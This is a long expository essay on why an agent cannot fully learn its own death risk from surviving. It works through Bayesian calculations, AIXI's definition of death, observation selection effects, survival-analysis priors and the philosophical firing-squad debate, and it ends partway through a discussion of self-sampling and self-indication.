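# Why Bayesian agents cannot learn their own mortality from observations made while alive

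## A learner whose data stop when it dies

A Bayesian agent, which may be a person, a computer program or a mathematical idealisation, assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses and revises them by Bayes's rule as data arrive. Given enough data, it can usually correct a bad starting opinion about a coin or tomorrow's weather. Correcting a bad opinion about its own chance of dying is harder, because it receives data only while it is alive. Its record may include any number of survivals but never its own death.

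Theorists of artificial intelligence encounter this problem in AIXI, an ideal agent that exists only as a mathematical definition. Researchers who estimate the rate of catastrophes from Earth's past know it as the "anthropic shadow", which the EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* describes as a bias in estimates that implicitly take the existence of human observers for granted.

The claim that an agent cannot learn its own mortality from what it observes while alive can mean at least three things, and one can be true while another is false. Distinguishing them requires some elementary probability and an exact definition of death.

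### Bayes's rule

*Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014), a reading for a statistics course at MIT, teaches Bayes' rule with a drawer of five coins. Two are fair and land heads with probability 0.5 (type A), two are slightly bent and land heads with probability 0.6 (type B), and one is badly bent and lands heads with probability 0.9 (type C). Somebody takes a coin at random, tosses it without showing it, and reports heads. Students must infer which type it is.

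Before the toss, the contents of the drawer settle how much to believe in each type: 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. These are the prior probabilities. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually came in, so for heads the likelihoods are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, add up the three products (they come to 0.62), and divide each product by that total. The results are the posterior probabilities, the beliefs to hold after the toss. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and data D:

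P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

where the bar means "given". The last column below repeats the calculation for a toss that came up tails.

| Coin type | Prior | Likelihood of heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior after heads | Posterior after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.323 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.387 | 0.421 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.290 | 0.053 |

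The probability of type B falls slightly after heads, even though a type B coin lands heads more often than not. A hypothesis becomes more probable only if it predicted the data better than its rivals did on average, and type B's 0.6 chance of heads is slightly below the average of 0.62. The posterior from one toss then serves as the prior for the next. After a second heads, type C becomes the most probable type, at 0.399.

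If the report had been only that the coin landed, it would not have changed the probabilities. Every type of coin lands with probability 1, so all three products equal the priors and the posterior equals the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains more generally that evidence true in both of two possibilities cannot distinguish them, so someone who was twice as confident in one as in the other should stay twice as confident.

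Before the toss, heads has probability 0.62 and tails 0.38. Weighted by these probabilities, the two possible posteriors for type A in the table average 0.62 × 0.323 + 0.38 × 0.526 = 0.4, which is the prior. A Bayesian therefore cannot expect in advance that a toss will push the belief in a particular direction. If heads would lower it, tails would raise it, and the two changes cancel on average. They cancel only if either result could be reported to the learner.

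Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. In the drawer example, the prior comes from counting the coins of each type, and Orloff and Bloom leave their students to think about what to do if nobody knows those counts. Philosophers disagree about which priors are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is internally coherent, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, roughly by spreading belief evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. Under either view, an agent can begin with a prior that fits its world badly, and it then depends on data to correct that prior.

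### Death as the end of perception

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an agent that takes an action in each cycle and receives a percept from the world in return. A percept consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. The agent's history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. The agent is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns the next action. An environment is a hypothesis about the world that gives, for each history and action, the probability of every percept that might come next.

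The agent dies at a step if no percept comes back. The rule then has no input, so the agent takes no further action and the cycle stops. This definition does not depend on biology, so it applies to a human being as well as a program.

The definition also yields a number. Take an environment in which, after some action, the agent sees a green light with probability 0.6 and a red light with probability 0.3, and in which nothing else can appear. The two add up to 0.9. The missing 0.1 is the probability that the agent sees nothing, now or ever again. In general the death risk at a step, given that the agent is alive and has a certain history, is

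death risk = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

The probability of death can vary with the action and with everything that has happened before. Martin and colleagues point out that any sequence of death probabilities can be represented by some environment of this kind. When the probability is the same at every step, *h* denotes it.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) distinguishes the usual endings in machine learning, after which the agent and its surroundings return to a starting state, from endings with no continuation for the agent and no reset from outside. A program that loses a video game, starts again and remembers the loss has not died in the sense meant here. After a thousand losses it has a thousand data points about losing, whereas a mortal agent has no data about its own death. *Embedded Universal Predictive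 Intelligence* (2025) counts it as the agent's death if either the world fails to produce a percept or the agent fails to produce an action.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think missing probability can be read as ignorance as naturally as it can be read as death. On this reading, the hypothesis simply makes no prediction about what happens next. They know of no strong argument that such gaps tend to coincide with a real chance of death. This is a fair warning about gaps in arbitrary hypotheses, and it will matter for AIXI, whose hypotheses have gaps for technical reasons. It does not affect a hypothesis deliberately written to include a risk of death.

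An agent that knows its death risk has no special difficulty accounting for it. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. One is safe and gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen there is a probability of one half that the interaction ends instead. Rewards are weighted by a half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action has an expected value of 1, and always choosing the dangerous one has an expected value of 2/3, so an agent that can calculate these values chooses the safe action. The difficulty arises when the agent does not know the probability of death and tries to learn it from experience.

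### Observation selection effects

Missing data are an old problem in statistics, usually illustrated with a fishing net. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Anthropic Bias* (2002) with this example, in a chapter that also circulates as *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*. You catch a hundred fish, and every one is longer than six inches. This would be good evidence that the pond has no much smaller fish if the net drew fish at random, but not if it lets small fish through. In that case you would have caught only large fish whatever the pond contained.

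Bostrom credits the example to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, whose original passage appears on MacTutor, a history-of-mathematics site at the University of St Andrews. Eddington's fish expert concludes from the catch that no sea creature is under two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects only to the first conclusion. That seems right, because a net that sorts by length spoils inferences about length but not every inference from the catch.

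The filter in the pond is a piece of equipment, but Bostrom is concerned with a different one, the requirement that somebody exist to have the data. An observation selection effect is a feature of the data that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. Bostrom's first example is that intelligent life evolved on Earth. We cannot conclude from this that it evolves easily on planets like Earth, because any intelligent being will find that its own planet produced intelligent life, however rare such life is. More data of the same kind do not help, because every other civilisation, if we could ask it by telepathy, would also say that intelligent life arose on its home planet.

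Bostrom adds that the example works only if intelligent life would have arisen *somewhere* on both hypotheses, and a good part of the later argument about death depends on similar conditions. If one hypothesis makes life so improbable that the whole universe would most likely be empty, the existence of observers counts against it, because there would probably be no observations if it were true. An observation selection effect is therefore a reason to re-examine the likelihoods, but it doesn't generally justify ignoring the fact that one exists.

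Death hides data from the person who dies, but usually not from others. Bostrom quotes Francis Bacon's story about a man in a temple whose hosts show him a picture of people who made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. The man asks where the pictures are of those who made vows and drowned. Bostrom treats this as a selection effect but not an observational one, since people on shore could have noticed which sailors never came back. Eddington, in another remark quoted by MacTutor, observed that human life is proverbially uncertain but that "few things are more certain than the solvency of a life-insurance company". An insurer has records of many other people's deaths, whereas the agent considered here has only its own history.

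### The puzzle, and three claims about it

An agent is in one of two worlds but does not know which. In both, a lamp shows green at every step while the agent is alive. The death risk *h* is 0 in the safe world and 0.1 in the deadly one. After twenty steps the agent has seen twenty green lights, and it would have seen the same in the other world if it had lived that long. Only the absence of a light could be evidence for the deadly world, and the agent cannot observe that because it would be dead. Martin and colleagues describe the agent's own death as the event "from which the agent can never learn".

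The twenty green lights may still be evidence. Heads looks the same whichever coin produced it, but a report of heads still changed the beliefs about the drawer because the three types of coin gave it different probabilities. Whether the lights are evidence likewise depends on the likelihood each world gives to "I am alive and have seen twenty green lights", and in particular on whether that likelihood includes the chance of having survived or takes survival as given. People who say that an agent cannot learn its own mortality may mean any of the following.

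One view, the no-evidence claim, is that survival gives an agent no evidence. On this view, an agent that checks whether it is alive can only find that it is. That result is certain under every hypothesis, so it can't help the agent choose between them. An agent that begins with even odds between the safe world and the deadly one should therefore still hold even odds after surviving twenty steps or a million.

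The one-direction claim is that survival is evidence, but can only lower the estimated risk. Martin and colleagues make this claim about AIXI, which grows more confident that its environment is safe as it survives real dangers. The drawer example would match this case if tails also removed the listener, so that only reports of heads could be heard. Each report favours type C, and the listener never hears a tails that might have favoured type A. Someone who hears "heads" is still right to move towards type C, whatever would have happened on tails. But the balance described earlier, in which possible rises and falls in the estimated risk cancel out, now includes a rise that the agent can never experience.

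The no-evidence claim and the one-direction claim contradict each other. For the same twenty lights, the estimate of death risk stays the same under the first claim and falls under the second. They are easy to confuse because both imply that merely continuing to live never raises an agent's estimate of its death risk.

On both views, survival is not evidence of danger. This leads to the too-late claim, which holds that whatever evidence survival provides cannot correct a mistaken prior in time for the agent to act. Suppose an agent is nearly certain that its world is safe, but the world is deadly and the agent could leave at any step. Its survival so far gives it no reason to leave, whether that survival counts for nothing or counts in favour of safety, and the event that would reveal the mistake also ends its chance to act. The too-late claim is therefore compatible with either view of survival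 as evidence. Someone who rejects the no-evidence claim, and thinks that twenty green lights support the safe world, can still agree that an overconfident agent in the deadly world will never see a light that makes it leave.

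## Calculating what survival does to an estimate of death risk

If an agent's likelihood includes the chance of having survived, seeing the twenty green lights can only lower its estimate of death risk, at least while that risk is constant. This is the one-direction claim. An agent that leaves out the chance of survival learns nothing about the risk from the lights, which is the no-evidence claim.

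### Two likelihoods for the same record

Suppose the death risk is the same number *h* at every step. A living agent survives the next step with probability 1 − h. To be alive after two steps it must survive the first and then the second, which has probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and for n steps the probability is (1 − h)^n. The lamp adds nothing to this, because it always shows green to a living agent. So the probability of being alive after n steps and having seen n green lights is

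full likelihood = (1 − h)^n

The alternative is to take survival as given and ask only how probable the lights are for an agent that has lived this long. That means dividing the full likelihood by the probability of surviving:

survival-conditioned likelihood = (1 − h)^n / (1 − h)^n = 1

The full likelihood is 1 when h is 0 and falls as h rises, so an agent that uses it shifts its belief towards lower values of h with each step it survives. The survival-conditioned likelihood is 1 for every value of h, so it leaves the prior unchanged after any number of steps.

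An agent can also take only part of its survival as given. If it treats surviving the first m of n steps as a precondition for reasoning at all, and surviving the rest as evidence, the likelihood is (1 − h)^(n − m). *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) examines a model of this kind, in which a species must last for some time before any of its members can study its past. For a species that has only just reached that point, m equals n and the likelihood is 1 for every extinction rate. Thomas thinks the early survival should count as evidence too, which restores the full likelihood, (1 − h)^n.

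### Two worlds and two thousand agents

Take equal priors on h = 0 and h = 0.1. The full likelihood of twenty steps is 1 in the safe world and 0.9^20 = 0.1216 in the deadly one. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.5 and 0.0608, which add up to 0.5608, so

P(deadly world | alive after 20 steps) = 0.0608 / 0.5608 = 0.108

The agent's probability that it is in the deadly world has fallen from 50% to 10.8%. Its estimate of the risk of dying at the next step is the average of the two worlds' risks, weighted by the probability of each world, so it has fallen from 5% to about 1.1%.

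We can check these figures by counting. To match the equal priors, we put 1,000 agents in the safe world and 1,000 in the deadly one, without telling them which world they are in.

| Steps survived | Agents still alive in the deadly world | Each survivor's probability of being in the deadly world | Each survivor's estimated risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 900 | 47.4% | 4.7% |
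| 10 | 349 | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 122 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

After twenty steps, all 1,000 agents in the safe world and about 122 in the deadly world are alive. Of these 1,122 survivors, 10.8% are in the deadly world, and each survivor gives the same probability to being there. Their beliefs are therefore calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies. Each survivor estimates a 1.1% risk of dying in the next step, which implies about 12 deaths among the 1,122. This matches the expected number of deaths, which is a tenth of the 122 agents in the deadly world. If the survivors had used the survival-conditioned likelihood, they would still estimate a 5% risk, which implies 56 deaths.

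The estimates are calibrated across the group, but no single survivor's estimate is accurate. Each of the 122 in the deadly world puts its risk at 1.1% when it is 10%. By step fifty, the few still alive there underestimate their risk by a factor of about 200. They have not reasoned badly, since they have the same evidence as the agents in the safe world, who overestimate a risk that is actually zero.

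The 878 dead agents have no beliefs. But a bystander who learned of one of these deaths would be certain that the agent had been in the deadly world, because nobody dies in the safe one. If we give each dead agent that posterior of 100%, the average over all 2,000 is

(1,122 × 0.108 + 878 × 1) / 2,000 ≈ 0.5

which is the prior. This is the same balance that held for the drawer of coins. Among the survivors alone the average is 10.8%, because every agent whose posterior would have risen is dead.

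The arithmetic also limits how often survival can mislead an agent badly. Surviving n steps multiplies the odds on the deadly world (its probability divided by that of the safe world) by (1 − h)^n, which is also the probability that an agent in the deadly world survives n steps. So only one in a thousand agents in the deadly world survives long enough for its odds on that world to fall by a factor of a thousand.

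All of this assumes that the proportion of agents who start out in each of the two worlds matches the prior. Philosophers disagree about whether the count also means that a lone agent, in the only world there is, must use the full likelihood.

### Survivors in medical studies

Medical statisticians routinely divide by the probability of survival to correct for left truncation, which occurs when people enter a study some time after the risk began. *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* gives the example of a health-record database that patients enter only after a certain test, so anyone who died before the test never appears in it. If an analyst counts the years before entry as years at risk, the results have what *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* calls an immortality bias, because nobody in the data could have died in those years.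 The remedy is to divide each person's likelihood by the probability of surviving to entry, as *Group lasso priors for Bayesian accelerated failure time models* (2024) does in a Bayesian setting. Someone who enters at step twenty then contributes a factor of 1 for the first twenty steps, so only later steps affect the estimate.

The same correction that appears to support the no-evidence claim also uses survival as evidence about a different unknown. *Incorporating delayed entry into the joint frailty model for recurrent events* (Böhnstedt, Gampe and colleagues, 2021) analyses infections and deaths among care-home residents who entered a trial aged 64 to 102. In its model, each resident has a "frailty", an unobserved number that affects that person's rates of both infection and death. To find how frailty is distributed among the residents who entered, the paper multiplies its distribution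 in the original population by the probability that a person with each frailty lives to the age of entry. This is Bayes's rule with the full likelihood. If frailer people die sooner, the survivors are less frail on average than the original population, and ignoring this biases the estimates.

Both steps also apply to the lamp. A study might recruit only living agents, at step twenty, from a population in which some share s began with a risk of 0.1 and the rest with no risk. A recruit's survival is no evidence about s, since the study could not have recruited a dead agent. But if the researchers already know that s was one half, they should give this recruit a 10.8% probability of having the high risk.

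An agent that is unsure which of two whole worlds it is in does not clearly match either case. It is uncertain about the world, as an agent uncertain about s is, but it was not selected from a pool of survivors.

### When the risk could be any number

Two values of h are enough to show which way belief moves, but an ignorant agent would have to consider every value between 0 and 1. The usual tool is a beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, both greater than zero, and gives each value of h a density (belief per unit of h) proportional to

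h^(a − 1) × (1 − h)^(b − 1)

With a = b = 1 the density is flat, which is the uniform prior. The average value of h is a/(a + b), and this is also the probability of dying at the first step. To take account of n survived steps, we multiply the density by the full likelihood (1 − h)^n. The result has the same form, with b + n in place of b, so

estimated risk at the next step = a / (a + b + n)

An agent with a uniform prior starts with an estimated death risk of 1/2 per step. After surviving twenty steps, its estimate is 1/22, or about 4.5%, and after a thousand it is 1/1,002.

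The formula is a special case of one that statisticians use for any repeated trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains that each trial adds 1 to a if the event happens and 1 to b if it doesn't. A prior with parameters a and b is equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b trials. A mortal agent adds 1 to b with each trial it survives, but it can never add to a, because the trial that would do so kills it.

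Winkler and colleagues consider cases where the event could have been recorded but has not happened yet, such as an airline that has never had a fatal accident. The standard shortcut is the Rule of Three, which takes 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n trials. The limit is the risk per trial, h, at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − h)^n = 0.05 gives h ≈ 3/n when n is large. For twenty steps, the rule gives 15%, while the exact solution is 13.9%.

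The 95% figure covers every agent that set out, including those that died. Suppose the true risk is 20% per step. Of 1,000 agents, about 12 survive twenty steps, and the rule leads all 12 to conclude wrongly that their risk is at most 15%. The rule still misleads no more than 5% of the original 1,000, because the other 988 or so died before they could draw any conclusion.

An upper limit is also the wrong number for predicting the next event. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the Rule of Three's limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the posterior average gave 5.3%. The limit is deliberately high, and a higher false-positive rate makes it less likely that a baby who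 tests positive has the disorder. An agent that wants the probability of dying at its next step should therefore use the average, a/(a + b + n).

### The next step and the whole future

An agent can think its next step almost perfectly safe and still be certain that it will die. To find the probability of surviving m more steps after n, average (1 − h)^(n + m) over the prior and divide by the average of (1 − h)^n. For a uniform prior these averages are 1/(n + m + 1) and 1/(n + 1), so

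P(survive m more steps | survived n) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), slightly more than one half. An agent that has survived 1,000 steps estimates its risk of dying at the next step at about 0.1%, yet gives itself only a 50.02% chance of surviving another 1,000. As m grows, the probability falls towards zero, so the agent assigns zero probability to living for ever, however long it has already lived.

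Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach nearly the same result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* for a computer program that has run without failing. They assume a constant failure rate and a flat prior over it, and find that the program has an even chance of running for as long again. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. To expect a median of a billion hours before failure, someone with no other knowledge would need to observe a billion hours of faultless running, or about 114,000 years.

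The even chance depends on a prior that contains no typical lifespan. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises a similar rule by the physicist J. Richard Gott, which amounts to assuming that anything of age T has a death rate of 1/T. A new theatre production, for instance, is likely to close at recognisable times, such as after the first reviews or when its star tires of the part, and a sensible prior would include them. An agent that knows how long others of its kind live should include that knowledge in its prior too.

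Under the uniform prior, the agent is also certain to die eventually, yet its life expectancy is infinite. Before its first step, its probability of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. Its expected number of steps is the sum of these probabilities, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. This happens because the agent assigns a small probability to risks so low that the lifespans they imply dominate the average. The same is true for any beta prior where a is 1 or less.

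*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) proves a counterpart for agents that act in continuous time. The agent has a constant but unknown rate of termination, with a gamma prior over the rate in place of the beta. After surviving for a time t, it expects a rate of α/(β + t), where α and β are the parameters of the prior. If α is 1 or less, the expected total of a steady positive reward is infinite, so the paper's examples use only α above 1.

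Believing that one may live for ever requires something that no beta prior has, a positive probability that h is exactly zero. Suppose an agent gives 1% to h = 0 and spreads the other 99% uniformly. After n steps the probability of h = 0 is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/(n + 1))

The agent's probability that it cannot die is 17.5% after it survives twenty steps and 91% after a thousand. An agent whose true risk of death is one in a thousand per step has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps, and if it does, it will be 91% sure that it cannot die.

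Engineers deliberately put some prior probability on a failure probability of exactly zero, because a program may have no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that the probability of running without failure for any length of time is at least the probability of having no faults. They also work out the worst-case forecast when nobody knows how to distribute the remaining prior probability. The worst case always puts all of it on a single non-zero failure probability. With a prior of one half on having no faults, a car fleet that has run for a year without a failure has more than an 80% chance of another such year, even in that worst case. The uniform prior would give only about 50%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how this family of methods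 is used for self-driving vehicles, including to support claims that software is free of faults.

Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a pessimistic prior can lead to an optimistic posterior. Suppose two agents each give 50% probability to h = 0. The first gives the other 50% to a risk of 1% per step, and the second gives it to a risk of 50% per step. The second agent starts with a much higher estimate of its risk, but after twenty steps it estimates its next-step risk at about 0.00005%, while the first estimates 0.45%. This is because the second agent would be very unlikely to have survived twenty steps if the risk were 50%. Adding extreme risks to a prior therefore does not keep an agent cautious for long, since surviving a few steps almost eliminates them. The agent continues to give substantial weight only to risks low enough that it had a fair chance of surviving this long.

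### What the prior still decides

Under the survival-conditioned likelihood, survival never changes an agent's belief about its risk. Under the full likelihood, survival does change the belief, but the result depends only on the prior and the number of steps survived. The true risk affects only the agent's chance of surviving. For example, suppose agents with a uniform prior use the full likelihood and face a risk of 0.1%, 1% or 10% per step. After twenty steps, about 98%, 82% and 12% of them, respectively, are alive, and every survivor estimates its risk at 4.5%.

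In ordinary learning, the data would distinguish these worlds and bring agents with different priors into agreement. Suppose two engineers test a component 1,000 times and see it fail 100 times. If one started with a = 1 and b = 1 and the other with a = 0.01 and b = 1, their estimates of the failure probability end up at 10.1% and 10.0%. Two mortal agents with the same priors who survive 1,000 steps estimate their death risk at about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The first agent's estimate has gone from about 50 times the second's to almost 100 times. In general, for two agents with first parameters a₁ and a₂, the ratio of their estimates tends to a₁/a₂ as n grows. Their proportional disagreement therefore persists even though both estimates, and the difference between them, go to zero.

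Winkler and colleagues use a medical example to show how much the choice of prior matters. A new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old one caused them in 15 of every 10,000. With a uniform prior, the risk for the next patient is 1/169, or 0.59%. With a = b = 0.5, another common ignorance prior, it is 0.30%. With a prior based on experience with the old agent, which has a = 0.042, it is 0.022%. They conclude that the supposedly "noninformative" priors are not really noninformative here. The Rule of Three does not avoid the choice either, because Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, find that only two of the common ignorance priors agree with it, one of them the uniform. Doctors can resolve the disagreement between priors by treating more patients until some react, but a mortal agent cannot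 collect equivalent data about its own death.

Great confidence in one's own safety must also come mostly from the prior, unless the agent has already lived for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer must believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million more. In one of the priors that would justify this conclusion, the observer began the test giving the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, so the 1,000 hours added about four percentage points.

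The prior also determines how the agent thinks risk might change over time, and survival may not help it learn which possibility is true. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to a world that is always safe and to one that is safe for twenty steps and kills it at the twenty-first. The agent is certain to survive the first twenty steps in both worlds, so the odds between them stay even under either likelihood. Its estimate of the risk at the next step is 0 until it has survived the twentieth step, and then jumps to 50%. The one-direction claim holds for a constant risk, but not here. The estimate rises even though the agent has survived every step, because the prior included a fatal twenty-first step from the start.

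## Whether being alive counts as evidence

A lone survivor must choose between the full likelihood, which includes the chance of having survived, and the survival-conditioned likelihood, which takes survival as given. Counting the survivors among two thousand agents favoured the full likelihood, but a lone agent belongs to no such group. Philosophers have argued about the choice since the late 1980s, mostly using the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad.

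### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie introduced the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad in *Universes* (1989), a book about why the universe is suitable for life. Rolston (1991), reviewing the book, describes a squad of fifty sharpshooters who all miss, leaving the prisoner to wonder whether they meant to. Leslie thinks he should suspect a plot, though one could object that there is nothing to explain because he would not be wondering if they had hit him.

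Suppose that marksmen who mean to kill each miss half the time. The probability that all fifty miss is then (1/2)^50, or about one in a million billion. Marksmen who have agreed to spare the prisoner are certain to miss. Before the volley, the prisoner gave such an agreement one chance in a million. If he uses the full likelihood afterwards, the odds rise to about a billion to one in favor of an agreement. If he uses the survival-conditioned likelihood, the probability of an agreement stays at one in a million.

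The plot corresponds to the safe world in the lamp puzzle, and the real execution corresponds to a deadly world with one extremely dangerous step.

### Sober's case for ignoring survival

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, argued that the prisoner's survival favours neither hypothesis. His main concern was the fine-tuning argument, which holds that the constants of physics lie in a narrow range that allows life, and that a designer of the universe would be more likely than mindless processes to produce such values. Sober objected that nobody could have observed values outside that range.

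Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, sets out the reasoning behind this objection before criticising it. The reasoning relies on the requirement to use all the available evidence, including how the data were obtained. For example, someone who knows only that a snake is approaching has some reason to fear death, but loses that reason on learning that it is a harmless corn snake.

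Eddington's fishing net seems to show how to include such information. In Kotzen's version, every throw brings up exactly one fish, so a net that lets small fish through is certain to bring up a large one, and the catch is no evidence about the pond. This suggests a rule: compare

P(E | H₁ and I) with P(E | H₂ and I)

where E is the observation, H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses, and I is whatever one knows about the process of observation.

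For the prisoner, I includes the fact that he is alive to observe anything. Given that fact, the probability that he finds himself alive is 1 whatever the marksmen intended, so he can learn nothing about their intentions from his survival. This is the no-evidence claim, derived from what looks like a sound rule about biased data.

The same rule gives a different answer for a bystander. If the marksmen had hit the prisoner, she would have seen him fall. Her presence does not guarantee his survival, so for her the two likelihoods are still 1 and one in a quadrillion, and she may infer a plot. The prisoner and the bystander should therefore draw opposite conclusions from his survival.

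Under Sober's rule, the prisoner and the bystander should draw different conclusions from his survival, which is less odd than it first appears. Two anglers who each land a large fish, one with a coarse net and the other with a fine one, should also draw different conclusions about the pond. But the angler with the coarse net can learn from the other's catch by asking about it. The prisoner gains nothing by asking the bystander what she saw, because he could hear her answer only if he had survived, and under the rule he must discount it for that reason. He can know everything she knows and agree that her reasoning is sound, yet the rule does not allow him to share her conclusion. Kotzen considers this a weakness of the rule.

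### Replies to Sober

Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, argues that Sober's view would require rejecting plainly correct inferences, and that it rests on a confusion about which information belongs in the background. Kotzen reports that Weisberg would include in the background only conditional statements about what one could not have observed. The prisoner's background would then contain "if they hit me, I will observe nothing", but not "I am alive". Since the conditional is true whether he lives or dies, even after he takes it into account, his chance of observing that he is alive is 1 if there was a plot and one in a quadrillion if there was none.

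A small change to the fishing example shows why an outcome can be informative even when nobody could have observed the alternative. Suppose one throw of the coarse net meets one fish at random, holds it if it is large and lets it through if it is small. The angler thinks that either 90% or 10% of the pond's fish are large. She could never land a small fish, but the probability of landing a large one is 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second, so a catch favours the first by nine to one. In Kotzen's version, the catch was uninformative because the net always came up with a fish. The prisoner's case is like the one in which the net may come up empty, except that the angler could notice an empty net and the prisoner could not notice his own death.

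Rolston mentions Leslie's own fishing example, in which an apparatus catches only fish exactly 23.2576 inches long, and every fish in the lake happens to be that length. An angler who caught a fish with it would learn a good deal about the lake, since in most lakes it would catch nothing.

Kotzen adds that it is unclear where the background ends. If it should contain everything known about the process of observation, it should presumably contain the fact that the process produced a large fish. Every hypothesis then gives the catch a probability of 1, and by the same reasoning no observation is ever evidence for anything. Someone who follows Sober's rule must explain why "I am alive" belongs in the background when "I caught a large fish" does not.

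Kotzen's own proposal comes from another variation on the net. A research assistant knows what is in the pond and wants the angler to catch the commoner kind of fish. He therefore hands over a net with large holes if most of the fish are large, and one with small holes if most are small. The angler receives the net with large holes and lands a large fish. By Sober's rule she has learned nothing, since that net would have produced a large fish from either pond. But the net itself reveals the answer. Kotzen therefore counts the information about the process as one more piece of evidence:

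P(E and I | H) = P(E | H and I) × P(I | H)

The full likelihood is the product of the two factors on the right. Sober's rule keeps the first factor and drops the second. For the prisoner, the first factor is 1 under both hypotheses, and the second is 1 if there was a plot and one in a quadrillion if there was not.

The formula also explains why Sober's rule works for Eddington's net. An angler who picks a net without regard to the pond is equally likely to have the coarse one whichever hypothesis is true, so the second factor makes no difference. The rule fails when the hypotheses imply different probabilities that the observation will take place at all, as hypotheses about an agent's death risk do whenever they imply different chances of surviving so far. Sober is still right that once the prisoner has counted the fact that he is there to observe, looking down and finding himself alive adds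 no further evidence.

Kotzen argues that a fact can be evidence even for someone who already knows it. The prisoner is certain that he is alive, so in one sense the probability that he is alive is 1 for him under every hypothesis. Kotzen compares him to somebody who knows that Mary has won a lottery three times in a row and only now wonders whether it was rigged. To judge that, the person needs to consider how likely three wins were if the lottery was fair. If knowing a fact made it useless as evidence, nobody could test a new hypothesis against old data.

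An agent that was alive before the danger can reach the same answer without any principle about background knowledge. Before the volley, the prisoner can ask how probable a plot would be if he survived. Bayes's rule gives odds of a billion to one in favor of a plot. Updating means adopting that probability once he survives. If he goes back to a probability of one in a million after the volley, he abandons his earlier judgment even though nothing has happened that it did not account for.

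This argument does not cover fine-tuning, because nobody was alive before the constants took their values. Kotzen still thinks that coming into existence can be evidence, just as surviving can. He imagines learning that doctors once had the fertilised egg he grew from, and either stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. His existence now seems to be evidence that they stored it carefully. Someone who still thinks existence cannot be evidence might accept that survival can, which is enough for the lamp puzzle because the agent there begins alive.

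Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, defends a view related to the no-evidence view. He holds that "I observe" is a precondition of inquiry and cannot help us choose between theories. He imagines a forest with a single wolf pack, equally likely to have five members or ten. Somebody promises to show you a wolf and does so. The odds remain even, because you would have seen a wolf in either case. He contrasts this with a forest that contains both packs, where a wolf met at random is twice as likely to come from the larger one. Burock thinks observing our own universe is like being shown the promised wolf.

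But the prisoner had no guarantee that he would observe anything. Burock rightly writes that any universe we consider must be compatible with our existence, but a real execution is also compatible with the prisoner's survival, at one chance in a quadrillion. Burock's wider argument supports using the full likelihood. He thinks that statements containing "I" or "here" reduce to ordinary facts, and describes a robot that reads "You are here" on a library map and updates its stored location. In the same way, the prisoner's "I am alive" becomes "the man at this wall is alive at noon", which is the fact from which the bystander infers a plot.

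### Reasoning as a random observer

Some philosophers analyse survival using general rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that one should reason as if picked at random from the actual observers in some reference class. Under the rival self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

SSA and SIA can assign very different probabilities. In a puzzle that Burock repeats, God flips a fair coin. On heads, he creates one person, who wears a red jacket. On tails, he creates one person in a red jacket and a million in blue ones. You wake in the dark and cannot see your jacket. Under SSA, heads still has a probability of one half, since you were sure to be one of the people in whichever world exists. Under SIA, tails is 1,000,001 times more probable than heads, because it creates 1,000,001 people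 instead of one.

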